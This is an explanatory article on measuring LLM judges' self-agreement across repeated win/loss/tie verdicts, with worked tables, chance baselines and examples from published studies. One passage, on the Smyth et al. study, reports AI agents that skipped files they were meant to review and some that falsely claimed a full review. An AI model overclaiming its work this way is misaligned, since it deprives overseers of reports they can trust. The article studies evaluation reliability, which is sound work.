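# Chance Agreement and Repeated Verdicts When a Judge Chooses Among Win, Loss and Tie

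## What does it mean for a judge to agree with itself?

Self-agreement is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when it judges the same case again. Statisticians call it intra-rater reliability, and researchers in fields such as essay grading and clinical diagnosis routinely report it. The question now arises in AI, where developers use large language models to grade other models' answers. They do this because open-ended answers usually have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive.

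In a common version of the task, the judge sees a question with two answers, A and B, and returns one of three verdicts: A wins, A loses, or the two tie. Each comparison is an *item*, and one complete pass of the judge over all the items, under stated conditions, is a *run*. The verdicts form a table with items as rows and runs as columns, and a measure of self-agreement summarises how alike the verdicts in each row are. A "win" always means that answer A won, even after a position swap, in which the judge sees the same two answers in the opposite order.

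### Why evaluators repeat runs, and why the verdicts change

A single run doesn't show how much a judge's verdicts would change if it were run again. This matters most when the results are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, used GPT-4o Mini as the judge and had it score 200 instances of each task ten times. The variation between runs was small compared with the full spread of scores across the tested models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

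Repeated runs can also improve the verdict. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models each judge three times whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. Taking the majority verdict raised accuracy against human labels from 69.8% to 72.3% for a DeepSeek-R1 model and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3.

An AI judge can give different verdicts on identical input because its text is generated by random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, one different word early on can lead to a different argument and a different verdict.

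A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should repeat exactly. In practice it often does not, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He at the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, explains why a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the additions. When two candidate tokens are almost equally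 probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks.

Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

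Such differences can change the scores. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports that accuracy varied by up to 15% across ten runs under supposedly deterministic settings, in tests of five hosted models on eight tasks. Some newer models don't let the user choose temperature 0. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

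The phrase "under stated conditions" therefore matters in the definition of a run. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave their judge byte-identical input every time, so any change of verdict came from the model and its servers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, showed 29 pairs of answers to each of two OpenAI models 50 times, but randomised which answer came first. Those verdicts could change because of token sampling or answer order, and the reported figures combine both effects.

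### Three measures on one small table

Suppose a judge gives these verdicts on six items in three runs (the data are invented):

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Pattern | Agreeing pairs of runs | Share of the most common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | win | win | all the same | 3 of 3 | 3/3 |
| 2 | win | win | win | all the same | 3 of 3 | 3/3 |
| 3 | loss | loss | loss | all the same | 3 of 3 | 3/3 |
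| 4 | win | win | tie | two against one | 1 of 3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | loss | tie | loss | two against one | 1 of 3 | 2/3 |
| 6 | win | loss | tie | all different | 0 of 3 | 1/3 |

If a judge gives an item a verdict of win, loss or tie in each of three runs, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sequences. All three verdicts match in 3 of them, exactly two match in 18, and all three differ in 6. The last pattern is possible only with a third outcome, because a judge limited to win and loss must repeat one of them by the third run.

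*Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs of runs that give the same verdict on an item, averaged over items. Three runs make three pairs, so six items give 18 comparisons. The six items have 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 0 matching pairs, for a total of 11, so pairwise agreement is 11/18, or 61.1%. Counted by pair instead, runs 1 and 2 match on four items, runs 1 and 3 on four, and runs 2 and 3 on three, which also totals 11.

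*All-runs agreement* is the share of items on which every run gives the same verdict. Items 1, 2 and 3 qualify, so the share is 3/6, or 50%. Item 4, where two of the three runs match, counts the same as item 6, where all three differ.

*Majority share* is the share of an item's runs that give its most common verdict, averaged over items. The six values add up to 14/3, so the average is 77.8%. The *flip rate* is one minus the majority share, here 22.2%. The name "majority" is slightly loose, since item 6 has no majority. Its three verdicts occur once each, so any of them can count as the most common, and its share is one third, the lowest a single item can have.

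The same definitions work for any number of runs. If an item has n runs, of which w are wins, l losses and t ties, its pairwise agreement is

[w(w − 1) + l(l − 1) + t(t − 1)] / [n(n − 1)],

because each of the w wins matches w − 1 other wins, and likewise for losses and ties, while each of the n verdicts has n − 1 others to match. Its majority share is the largest of w, l and t divided by n. It counts towards all-runs agreement only if that largest number is n.

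So the same verdicts yield 50%, 61.1% or 77.8% agreement, depending on the measure, and a report that gives only "the runs agreed 78% of the time" doesn't identify which measure it used. None of the three corrects for chance agreement. The table holds 9 wins, 6 losses and 3 ties, and those proportions determine how much agreement chance alone would produce. Coefficients such as kappa try to remove that amount.

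The flip rate measures how often a run departs from the most common verdict on an item. Two single runs differ from each other at least that often. If the most common verdict appears m times in n runs, any given verdict matches at most m − 1 of the other n − 1, so pairwise agreement is at most (m − 1)/(n − 1), which never exceeds the majority share m/n. Yagubyan found a mean flip rate of 13.6% and concluded that roughly one in seven evaluations would change if re-run, but the true share could be much higher. For example, an item that splits 43 to 7 over 50 runs has a flip rate of 14%, yet 43 × 7 = 301 of its 1,225 pairs of runs disagree, or 24.6%.

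Yagubyan also treats a flip rate of 50% as a sign of random behaviour, which fits two outcomes better than three. One question had a flip rate of 56%, so its most common verdict appeared in only 22 of 50 runs. With only two outcomes, the more common one would appear at least 25 times, so the judge must have given all three verdicts on that question.

Reporting the unanimity rate and the majority share together is more informative than reporting either alone. Smyth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 774 reports by AI agents that had not opened every file they were supposed to review. The judge classified each report by whether it admitted the gap, left it unmentioned, or falsely claimed a full review. Over eight runs, 705 reports (91.1%) got the same class every time, and the majority share, the average fraction of verdicts that went to a report's most common class, was 0.977. These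 figures imply that on the other 69 reports the most common class took about 74% of the verdicts, or close to six out of eight, so most of those reports still had a clear favourite.

### "Three-way" and "pairwise" each have two meanings

"Three-way agreement" can refer to agreement among three possible outcomes or across three runs. Both senses applied when Haldar and Hockenmaier tested judges on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations for which the judge prefers one model, prefers the other, or declares a tie. They ran each judge three times, and the most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of items.

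In other studies, the number of possible outcomes differs from the number of runs. Smyth and colleagues use three outcomes and eight runs. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), the judge gives three verdicts on whether a response meets a criterion, and each verdict is either "present" or "not present". A reader who confuses the two numbers will misjudge the result, because the number of outcomes affects how often verdicts match by chance, while the number of runs sets how many verdicts must match for an item to count towards all-runs agreement.

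"Pairwise" has a similar problem, because a pairwise *comparison* is between two answers, while pairwise *agreement* is between two runs. Pairwise agreement can therefore be measured even when the judge saw only one answer. The judge in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* never compares answers, yet the paper rightly reports pairwise agreement of 94.6% to 95.2% across its datasets, alongside all-runs agreement of 91.9% to 92.9%. In Yagubyan's "pairwise trials" the judge does see two answers, but the main figure from them is a flip rate, not pairwise agreement.

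Both senses of "pair" can appear in one sentence. *JudgeProfile* (2026) analyses 19 AI judges on 50,013 response pairs and 171 judge pairs. A response pair is one item made up of two answers. A judge pair is two columns of the table, so 19 judges make 19 × 18/2 = 171 pairs.

### Agreement with itself, with other judges, and with the right answer

Those 171 pairs compare different judges rather than repeated verdicts from one judge. The arithmetic is the same for both, but the meaning of the result depends on what the columns contain. The result is self-agreement if every column comes from the same judge, and agreement between judges, or inter-rater reliability, if the columns come from different judges. If one column is an answer key or a set of human labels, the share of verdicts that match it measures correctness, as far as the key can be trusted.

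Comparisons between AI and human judges often mix self-agreement with agreement between judges. Yagubyan compares an AI self-agreement of 86% with a figure of 81% for human evaluators on MT-Bench. The 86% is the share of a single model's repeated runs that gave its majority verdict, whereas the 81% is agreement between different people. The closer AI counterpart to the 81% is how often Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict, which was on 22 of 29 questions (76%). A comparable human figure for self-agreement is hard to find because, as Haldar and Hockenmaier point out, existing benchmarks do not record how often human graders repeat their own ratings.

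A judge can agree with itself and still be wrong. One that answers "win" to everything scores 100% on all three measures but is right only on the items where A is better. But inconsistent verdicts limit how often a judge can be right. If each item has one correct outcome, the share of runs that get it right cannot exceed the share that give the item's most common verdict, so average accuracy cannot exceed the majority share. The judge in the six-item table therefore cannot be more than 77.8% accurate, whatever the correct outcomes are.

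A judge can agree with itself almost every time and still match human scores poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two open models score 300 short responses from 0 to 100, three times each, and had nine people score the same responses. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score in all three runs on 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them does not explain the gap. LLaMA-3-8B, the more consistent model, was also the worse match, overrating responses by 23 points on average. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the size of the gap may not carry over to newer judges.

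Agreement between judges cannot safely replace a human check either. Tiwari's two models correlated with each other at 0.531, more closely than either did with the people, which can happen when judges share a fault. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern on a different task. An AI judge marked passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities and assigned each passage a category. The categories agreed at an average of 0.875 over three runs with identical settings. The passages marked in the Hausa stories matched between runs with an F1 score of 0.819, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and surplus passages. The F1 score against the human annotations was 0.080 under strict matching and 0.460 under the most lenient rule.

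## How much agreement would chance alone produce?

A judge that chose its verdicts at random would still repeat itself on some items. The *chance baseline* is the value an agreement measure would take for such a judge. Each of the three measures needs its own baseline, because random verdicts produce matching pairs far more often than matching triples.

The calculation starts from the *outcome shares*, the proportions of all verdicts that are wins, losses and ties (statisticians call them marginals). In the six-item table these are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If every verdict is an independent draw from those shares, two runs both return a win on a given item with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, both return a loss with probability 1/9, and both return a tie with probability 1/36. Only one of these can happen on any item, so the probabilities add up to 14/36, and the pairwise baseline is 38.9%. For any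 set of shares p, the baseline is the sum of the squared shares, Σp².

The all-runs baseline, the probability that all N runs draw the same outcome by chance, is Σp^N. For three runs on the same table, it is 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/216 = 1/6, or 16.7%. The pairwise baseline does not depend on the number of runs, because every pair has the same chance of matching.

### Three runs with equal shares

When wins, losses and ties are equally common, all 27 possible sequences of three verdicts are equally likely. Here they are in full, with W for win, L for loss and T for tie:

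| Pattern | Sequences | Number | Agreeing pairs | Share of the most common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | WWW, LLL, TTT | 3 | 3 of 3 | 3/3 |
| Two against one | WWL, WLW, LWW, WWT, WTW, TWW, LLW, LWL, WLL, LLT, LTL, TLL, TTW, TWT, WTT, TTL, TLT, LTT | 18 | 1 of 3 | 2/3 |
| All different | WLT, WTL, LWT, LTW, TWL, TLW | 6 | 0 of 3 | 1/3 |

The 27 sequences contain 81 pairs of verdicts. Of these, 3 × 3 + 18 × 1 = 27 match, so pairwise agreement is 1/3, as the formula predicts. All-runs agreement is 3/27, or 1/9. The majority share is (3 × 1 + 18 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3)/27 = 17/27, or 63.0%.

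When a judge can choose only win or loss, three runs have eight possible sequences, two with all verdicts the same and six with a two-to-one split. If both outcomes are equally likely, chance alone gives 1/2 for pairwise agreement, 1/4 for all-runs agreement and 3/4 for majority share. A majority share of 75% is therefore equal to chance with two outcomes, but 12 points above chance with three equally common ones.

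### Uneven shares raise the baseline

Real judges rarely use the three outcomes equally often. Suppose 60% of verdicts are wins, 30% losses and 10% ties. The pairwise baseline is then 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, or 46%, and the all-runs baseline for three runs is 0.216 + 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.244, or 24.4%.

Calculating the majority share also requires the probability that all three verdicts differ. Each of the six orders of win, loss and tie has probability 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018, for a total of 10.8%. The verdicts split two against one on the remaining 64.8% of items. The majority share is then 0.244 + 0.648 × 2/3 + 0.108 × 1/3 = 71.2%.

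All three figures are higher than with equal shares, and for pairwise agreement a short identity shows why:

Σp² = 1/3 + Σ(p − 1/3)².

To check this, expanding the last term gives Σp² − (2/3)Σp + 3 × 1/9. The shares sum to 1, so the term equals Σp² − 1/3. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the baseline is never below 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only when every share is 1/3. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 AI judges, mistakenly attributes high chance agreement to balanced labels, which produce the lowest chance agreement.

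The same is true of the all-runs baseline, Σp^N. Moving a little share from a rarer outcome to a more common one raises the common outcome's p^N by more than it lowers the rarer one's, so the sum rises. For the majority share with three runs, the baseline is 2/3, plus a third of the probability that all verdicts match, minus a third of the probability that all differ. Equal shares minimize the first probability and maximize the second, so they give the lowest baseline.

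The effect can make a high agreement figure meaningless. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe two people sorting utterances into two categories, one of which covers 95% of the material. The two would agree 90.5% of the time by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

AI judges can be nearly as lopsided. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave judges 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and showed every pair in both orders, for 700 games. Mistral-7B, a small open model, chose "tie" in 618 of them with the Arena-Hard prompt. The ties alone contribute (618/700)² = 77.9 percentage points to its pairwise baseline. The paper doesn't break down the other 82 games, but if they were wins and losses, they add at least another 0.7 points.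 A tie was never correct on these pairs, and this judge scored 6.57%.

Other judges in the same test had very different baselines, calculated here from the verdict counts that Tan and colleagues report:

| Judge | A better | B better | Tie | No readable verdict | Chance that a rerun gives the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-33B | 344 | 264 | 92 | 0 | 40.1% |
| AutoJ | 289 | 378 | 33 | 0 | 46.4% |
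| Skywork-LLaMA-3.1B-8B | 346 | 354 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| PandaLM-7B | 45 | 114 | 479 | 62 | 60.1% (readable verdicts only) |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard prompt | not reported | not reported | 618 | not reported | at least 78.6% |

These are chance baselines for judging the same games again in the same order, not measurements of how often the judges repeat their verdicts. An 80% repeat rate would be twice the chance rate for JudgeLM-33B but almost exactly the chance rate for Mistral-7B. The judges are all old by now, but a new judge with the same counts would have the same baseline.

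### Baselines for two to eight runs

Finding the majority share for more runs requires listing the possible splits. With five runs and three equally likely outcomes, there are 3⁵ = 243 sequences. The most common verdict appears five times in 3 of them, four times in 30, three times in 120 and twice in 90. On average, it appears 675/243 ≈ 2.78 times in five runs, or 55.6% of the time. If the outcomes have unequal shares, the probability of a split of w wins, l losses and t ties in N runs is N!/(w! l! t!) times each outcome's share raised to the power of its count. The baseline is then the probability-weighted average of the largest count, divided by N.

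| Measure | Runs | Two equal outcomes | Three equal outcomes | Three outcomes, 60/30/10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | any number | 50% | 33.3% | 46% |
| All-runs agreement | 2 | 50% | 33.3% | 46% |
| All-runs agreement | 3 | 25% | 11.1% | 24.4% |
| All-runs agreement | 5 | 6.25% | 1.23% | 8.02% |
| All-runs agreement | 8 | 0.78% | 0.05% | 1.69% |
| Majority share | 2 | 75% | 66.7% | 73% |
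| Majority share | 3 | 75% | 63.0% | 71.2% |
| Majority share | 5 | 68.8% | 55.6% | 66.1% |
| Majority share | 8 | 63.7% | 50.9% | 63.2% |

With more runs, the all-runs baseline falls towards zero, while the majority share falls towards the largest outcome share, which is 50%, 33.3% or 60% in these three columns. The all-runs baseline falls more slowly when the largest share is higher. If 90% of a judge's verdicts are the same, all eight runs agree by chance on at least 43% of items, compared with 0.05% when the three outcomes are equally common.

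The baseline for the flip rate rises with the number of runs. Over 50 runs, as in Yagubyan's experiment, a fair coin lands on its more common side 27.8 times on average, which gives a flip rate of 44.4%, not 50%. With three equally likely verdicts, the most common one would appear about 20 times, for a flip rate of about 60%. Yagubyan's question with a flip rate of 56% was therefore close to what random choice among three verdicts would produce.

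If wins, losses and ties were equally common, three runs would all agree by chance 11.1% of the time. Chance alone would produce the 61.3% agreement that Haldar and Hockenmaier found for Qwen 3 only if a single outcome made up about 85% of the verdicts.

The chance baseline is an average, so agreement on a small set of items can differ from it considerably by luck. If two runs assign win, loss and tie at random with equal probability to 100 items, they match on about 33 items on average, but any number of matches from about 24 to 43 would be unremarkable.

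### Three definitions of chance

So far the shares have come from all the runs together, but there are two other common choices. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) explains the difference by having each rater throw a die with one side per outcome. The die can be fair, each rater can have a different die loaded to match how often that rater used each outcome, or all the raters can share one die loaded to match the overall proportions.

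In the six-item table, run 1 gave 4 wins, 2 losses and no ties, run 2 gave 3, 2 and 1, and run 3 gave 2 of each. Under the "own shares" definition, runs 1 and 2 match by chance with probability (4 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 0 × 1)/36 = 44.4%. The probability is 33.3% for each of the other two pairs, so the average across the three pairs is 37.0%. Multiplying the three runs' shares of each outcome and adding the products gives the probability that all three match by chance, (4 × 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 × 2)/216 = 14.8%. Warrens (2012) uses this rule for three raters in *On the Equivalence of Multirater Kappas Based on 2-Agreement and 3-Agreement*.

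| | Pairwise agreement | All-runs agreement | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 33.3% | 11.1% | 63.0% |
| Each run's own shares | 37.0% | 14.8% | 65.4% |
| Shares pooled over runs | 38.9% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Observed | 61.1% | 50.0% | 77.8% |

The main advantage of uniform guessing is that it needs no data, but its baseline depends on how many outcomes the prompt offers. Artstein and Poesio repeat an old objection that adding categories nobody uses lowers the baseline and makes the same verdicts look better. An AI judge's prompt can also create this problem. The Arena-Hard prompt offers five verdicts, because a win or a loss can be slight or clear, and Tan and colleagues merged them into three. A uniform guess among the original five gives a pairwise baseline of 20%. Merging those guesses into win, loss and tie gives shares of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and a baseline of 36%.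 A uniform guess among the merged three gives 33.3%.

Pooled shares never give a lower pairwise baseline than each run's own shares. For two runs with shares p and q, the pooled baseline is higher by Σ((p − q)/2)², which is zero only if the two runs have the same shares. The gap is usually small. In a worked example by Artstein and Poesio, two people sorted the same 100 utterances into three categories. One split them 46, 44 and 10, and the other split them 52, 32 and 16. Chance agreement is 39.6% with own shares and 40.1% with pooled shares.

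The gap widens when two judges lean in opposite directions. Suppose one gives 80% wins, 10% losses and 10% ties, and the other gives 10% wins, 80% losses and 10% ties. The chance baseline is 17% when calculated from each judge's own shares and 41.5% when calculated from their pooled shares. The lower figure is how often these two judges would match by luck. The higher one is how often two random draws from their combined verdicts would match, regardless of which judge gave them.

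For repeated runs of one judge, pooling is usually better. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, note that studies of a single observer often treat the repeats as interchangeable, meaning that the order of an observer's verdicts on a patient doesn't matter. Runs of an AI judge under identical conditions fit that description, so any difference between their shares is sampling noise. If conditions changed between runs, for example through a model update, the runs are no longer interchangeable and using each run's own shares makes more sense.

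The pooled baseline also has a small-sample version, which Krippendorff's alpha uses. Drawing two verdicts from the pile of 18 without putting the first back gives (9 × 8 + 6 × 5 + 3 × 2)/(18 × 17) = 35.3%, compared with 38.9% when the first goes back. With hundreds of items, the difference nearly disappears.

### One evenly spread judge fixes the baseline at a third

Under the own-shares definition, if one of two judges gives wins, losses and ties equally often, chance agreement is 1/3 whatever the other judge does. Let the other judge's shares be a, b and c. The chance of a match is

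a × 1/3 + b × 1/3 + c × 1/3 = (a + b + c)/3 = 1/3,

because the shares sum to 1. Whatever verdict the second judge gives, the first gives the same one a third of the time. Even a judge that calls every item a tie would match at that rate. With K outcomes instead of three, the same argument gives 1/K.

Run 3 in the six-item table, for example, used each outcome twice, so its chance agreement with run 1 is exactly 1/3, even though run 1 never returned a tie. Vanbelle and colleagues report a similar real case, in which two experts classified 33 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspicious or pathological. One expert used the categories 14, 13 and 6 times, and the other used them almost equally, 10, 11 and 12 times. The chance agreement calculated from each expert's own category shares is 32.6%, and the experts agreed on 69.7% of the recordings.

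When researchers compare an AI judge with human labels balanced so that wins, losses and ties are equally common, the own-shares baseline is 1/3 for every judge, even one like Mistral-7B that nearly always calls a tie. The pooled-shares baseline still varies, because it mixes the two sets of verdicts and so rises when either is lopsided. The baseline for three runs also varies, because if one run's verdicts are evenly spread, the chance that all three match is a third of the chance that the other two match.

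### What the baseline assumes

Every formula in this section assumes that the verdict does not depend on the item. A random judge that gives 60% wins is just as likely to return a win when answer A is excellent as when it is blank. The formulas also assume that verdicts are independent, so knowing one run's verdict on an item does not help predict the next run's.

Real judges respond to the items, which raises their agreement above the baseline. Suppose a judge returns a win 90% of the time on half the items and 10% on the rest, and otherwise returns a loss. Wins and losses each make up half of its verdicts overall, so the pairwise baseline is 50%. But on any one item, two runs match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If runs on the same item are independent, agreement exceeds the pairwise baseline by the variance of each outcome's probability across items, summed over the outcomes. Here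 that is 0.4² + 0.4² = 32 percentage points.

Agreement above chance shows that the verdicts depend on something about the items, which could be quality, length or anything else the judge responds to. For example, if a judge always prefers the longer answer, and the longer answer is in position A half the time, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, but the actual agreement is 100%.

Judges can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, took 84 of the most confident errors made by Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, and checked how three language models had judged the same cases. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the expected rate would have been 50.3%, a figure that accounts for how often each model gave the same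 wrong answer on similar cases.

Some of these errors may reflect doubtful labels, since the human raters split on 62 of the 72 cases that had several raters. The size of the effect also varies. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors when 47.9% was expected, but on one set of essays they repeated errors no more often than expected. Even so, Rao and Callison-Burch give good reason not to assume that judges make errors independently.

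The baseline also doesn't estimate how many of the observed matches came from guessing. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, with more than 300 people who judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers and set the lengths so that people would guess only between the two longest bars. Two people guessing between two bars are as likely to agree on the wrong one as on the right one, so the researchers doubled the number of wrong agreements to estimate how many agreements in total came from guessing.

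By that measure, guessing produced matches on 13% of judgements on average. Baselines built from the raters' shares gave about 57%, and assuming uniform guessing gave 26%. The share-based figures also moved in the wrong direction. As the task went from easiest to hardest, matches from guessing rose from 2% to 38%, while the pooled baseline fell from 63% to 51%. The experiment relies on people agreeing on a wrong bar only by luck. AI judges share errors, so the same method probably would not work on them.

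Other models of chance try to describe guessing directly. In the "occasional guessing" model, raters usually know the answer and guess only when they don't. Westover, Westover and Westover (2024), in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model*, show that chance agreement under this model equals the observed rate of disagreement. With two outcomes and even odds, for example, the raters agree half the time and disagree half the time whenever at least one of them guesses, so chance agreements are as common as disagreements.

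The two approaches give very different numbers for the same judge. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, the judge chose between two verdicts and its pairwise agreement was about 95%. Under the occasional-guessing model, about 5% of pairs matched by luck. The chance baseline is at least 50%, because it describes a judge that guesses on every item.

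## Why is pairwise agreement higher than all-runs agreement?

When one of three runs gives a different verdict from the other two, only one of the three pairs agrees. The item therefore scores one third on pairwise agreement and zero on all-runs agreement.

### The identity for three runs

Let U be the share of items on which all three runs agree, S the share that split two against one, and D the share on which all three differ. Every item falls into one of these groups, so U + S + D = 1. An item has three matching pairs out of three in the first group, one in the second and none in the third. Averaging over items gives

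pairwise agreement = U + S/3.

All-runs agreement is U alone, so the gap between the two measures is S/3. In the six-item table, U is 3/6 and S is 2/6, so pairwise agreement is 1/2 + 1/9 = 11/18, the same 61.1% as counting the pairs directly. The gap reaches its maximum of 33.3 percentage points only when every item splits two against one.

The measures are equal when S is zero, which means that on every item the runs either all agree or all differ. They are always equal with two runs, because two runs make a single pair. With four or more runs and three outcomes, at least one verdict must repeat on each item, so the measures are equal only if all runs agree on every item.

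Pairwise agreement is never lower than all-runs agreement, regardless of the number of runs. A unanimous item counts as 1 in both measures. Any other item counts as 0 in all-runs agreement and as 0 or more in pairwise agreement.

### With two outcomes, each measure determines the other

If the judge can answer only yes or no, three runs can't all differ. D is then zero, S is 1 − U, and the identity becomes

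pairwise agreement = U + (1 − U)/3 = (1 + 2U)/3.

Warrens proves the same result in a different form. For three raters and two categories, the three pairwise agreements add up to one plus twice the three-way agreement.

The three yes-or-no verdicts per criterion in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* provide a check:

| Dataset | All three verdicts agree | Pairwise agreement from the formula | Pairwise agreement reported |
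|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 91.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Science | 92.4% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Rubrics as Rewards Science | 92.9% | 95.3% | 95.2% |

Rounding in the published figures accounts for the two differences of 0.1 points.

The flip rate also follows from U. It equals (1 − U)/3, because each split item has one dissenting verdict out of three. In a larger sample from the same paper, all three verdicts agreed on 96.19% of cases and 1.27% of individual verdicts differed from the majority, which matches the formula. The judge's pairwise agreement on that sample must have been 97.5% and its majority share 98.7%.

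The formula is useful when a paper reports only one measure. *AgentRewind* (2026) tested AI agents on 82 long tasks, with four strategies for recovering from errors and two models. It ran each of the 656 combinations three times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The three results matched in 490 combinations, or 74.7%, so pairwise agreement was (1 + 2 × 0.747)/3 = 83.1%. For the least consistent pairing of strategy and model, all three matched on only 40 of 82 tasks (48.8%), but pairwise agreement was 65.9%. The marking program always gives the same result for the same final state, so these figures describe how repeatable the agents were.

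With four runs, all-runs agreement no longer determines pairwise agreement, even with two outcomes, because a split can be three against one or two against two. Warrens gives two invented data sets in which four raters each judge 15 cases and all agree on 10, so all-runs agreement is 66.7% in both. In one, the other five cases split three against one, so half of their pairs match and pairwise agreement is 83.3%. In the other, those five split two against two, so a third of their pairs match and pairwise agreement is 77.8%.

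### A third outcome breaks the link at three runs

With win, loss and tie, items that aren't unanimous can either split two against one or differ completely. Both patterns count as zero in all-runs agreement, but only the first adds to pairwise agreement. Here are two invented tables of six items:

| Item | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | WWW | WWW |
| 2 | WWW | WWW |
| 3 | LLL | LLL |
| 4 | WWL | WLT |
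| 5 | LLT | LTW |
| 6 | TTW | TWL |
| All-runs agreement | 50% | 50% |
| Pairwise agreement | 66.7% | 50% |
| Majority share | 83.3% | 66.7% |

Each table holds 9 wins, 6 losses and 3 ties, so the pooled chance baselines are also the same. Neither the outcome shares nor all-runs agreement can distinguish a judge whose runs usually produce one verdict more often than the others on a difficult item from one whose runs scatter across win, loss and tie.

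All-runs agreement still limits what pairwise agreement can be. The lowest value occurs when every item that isn't unanimous has three different verdicts, and the highest when all of those items split two against one:

U ≤ pairwise agreement ≤ (1 + 2U)/3.

For example, Qwen 3's all-runs agreement was 61.3% in Haldar and Hockenmaier's test, so its pairwise agreement must be between 61.3% and 74.2%. Rearranging the inequality shows that if pairwise agreement is P, all-runs agreement is between (3P − 1)/2 and P, or between zero and P if P is below a third. If pairwise agreement is 80%, all three runs agree on between 70% and 80% of items.

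If a report gives both P and U for three runs, readers can calculate the shares of all three patterns, because S is 3(P − U) and D is 1 − U − S. They can also calculate the majority share, which is U + 2S/3 + D/3, or P + (1 − U)/3. Any two of P, U and the majority share therefore determine the third.

Two papers on AI agents in finance can be combined in this way. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same invented cases. In one task, the agent chose whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate a transaction alert. In the other, it chose whether to fix a data error automatically, escalate it or quarantine the record. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same decision in all three runs on 68% of the 50 alerts and 94% of the 50 data errors, or 81 of the 100 cases.

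Khatchadourian's follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), reports a majority share of 93.7% for the same model. If all 19 remaining cases split two against one, the majority share would be (81 + 19 × 2/3)/100 = 93.67%. A single case with three different decisions would have lowered it to 93.33%. So every disagreement was two against one, and pairwise agreement was (81 + 19/3)/100 = 87.3%, a figure that appears in neither paper.

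With more runs, all-runs agreement leaves more room for pairwise agreement to vary. A unanimous item with one verdict changed still has (N − 2)/N of its pairs matching, where N is the number of runs. At the other extreme, the verdicts spread as evenly as possible over the three outcomes. The last column shows what that means for a judge with 80% all-runs agreement:

| Runs | Matching pairs with one dissenter | Matching pairs with the most even split | Pairwise agreement when all-runs agreement is 80% |
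|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 0% | 80.0% to 86.7% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 84.0% to 92.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 85.0% to 95.0% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 26.7% | 85.3% to 96.0% |

### More runs lower all-runs agreement but not expected pairwise agreement

Adding a run can break unanimity on an item but can't restore it, so all-runs agreement on a fixed set of items can only fall or stay the same as runs are added. Pairwise agreement is an average over pairs, and a new pair is no more likely to disagree than an old one if the conditions stay the same.

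In the six-item table, the three pairs of runs match on four, four and three items. An evaluator who stopped after two runs would find agreement of 66.7% or 50%, depending on the pair. The average over the three pairs is 61.1%, which is also the pairwise agreement for all three runs. All-runs agreement averages 61.1% for two runs but falls to 50% for three.

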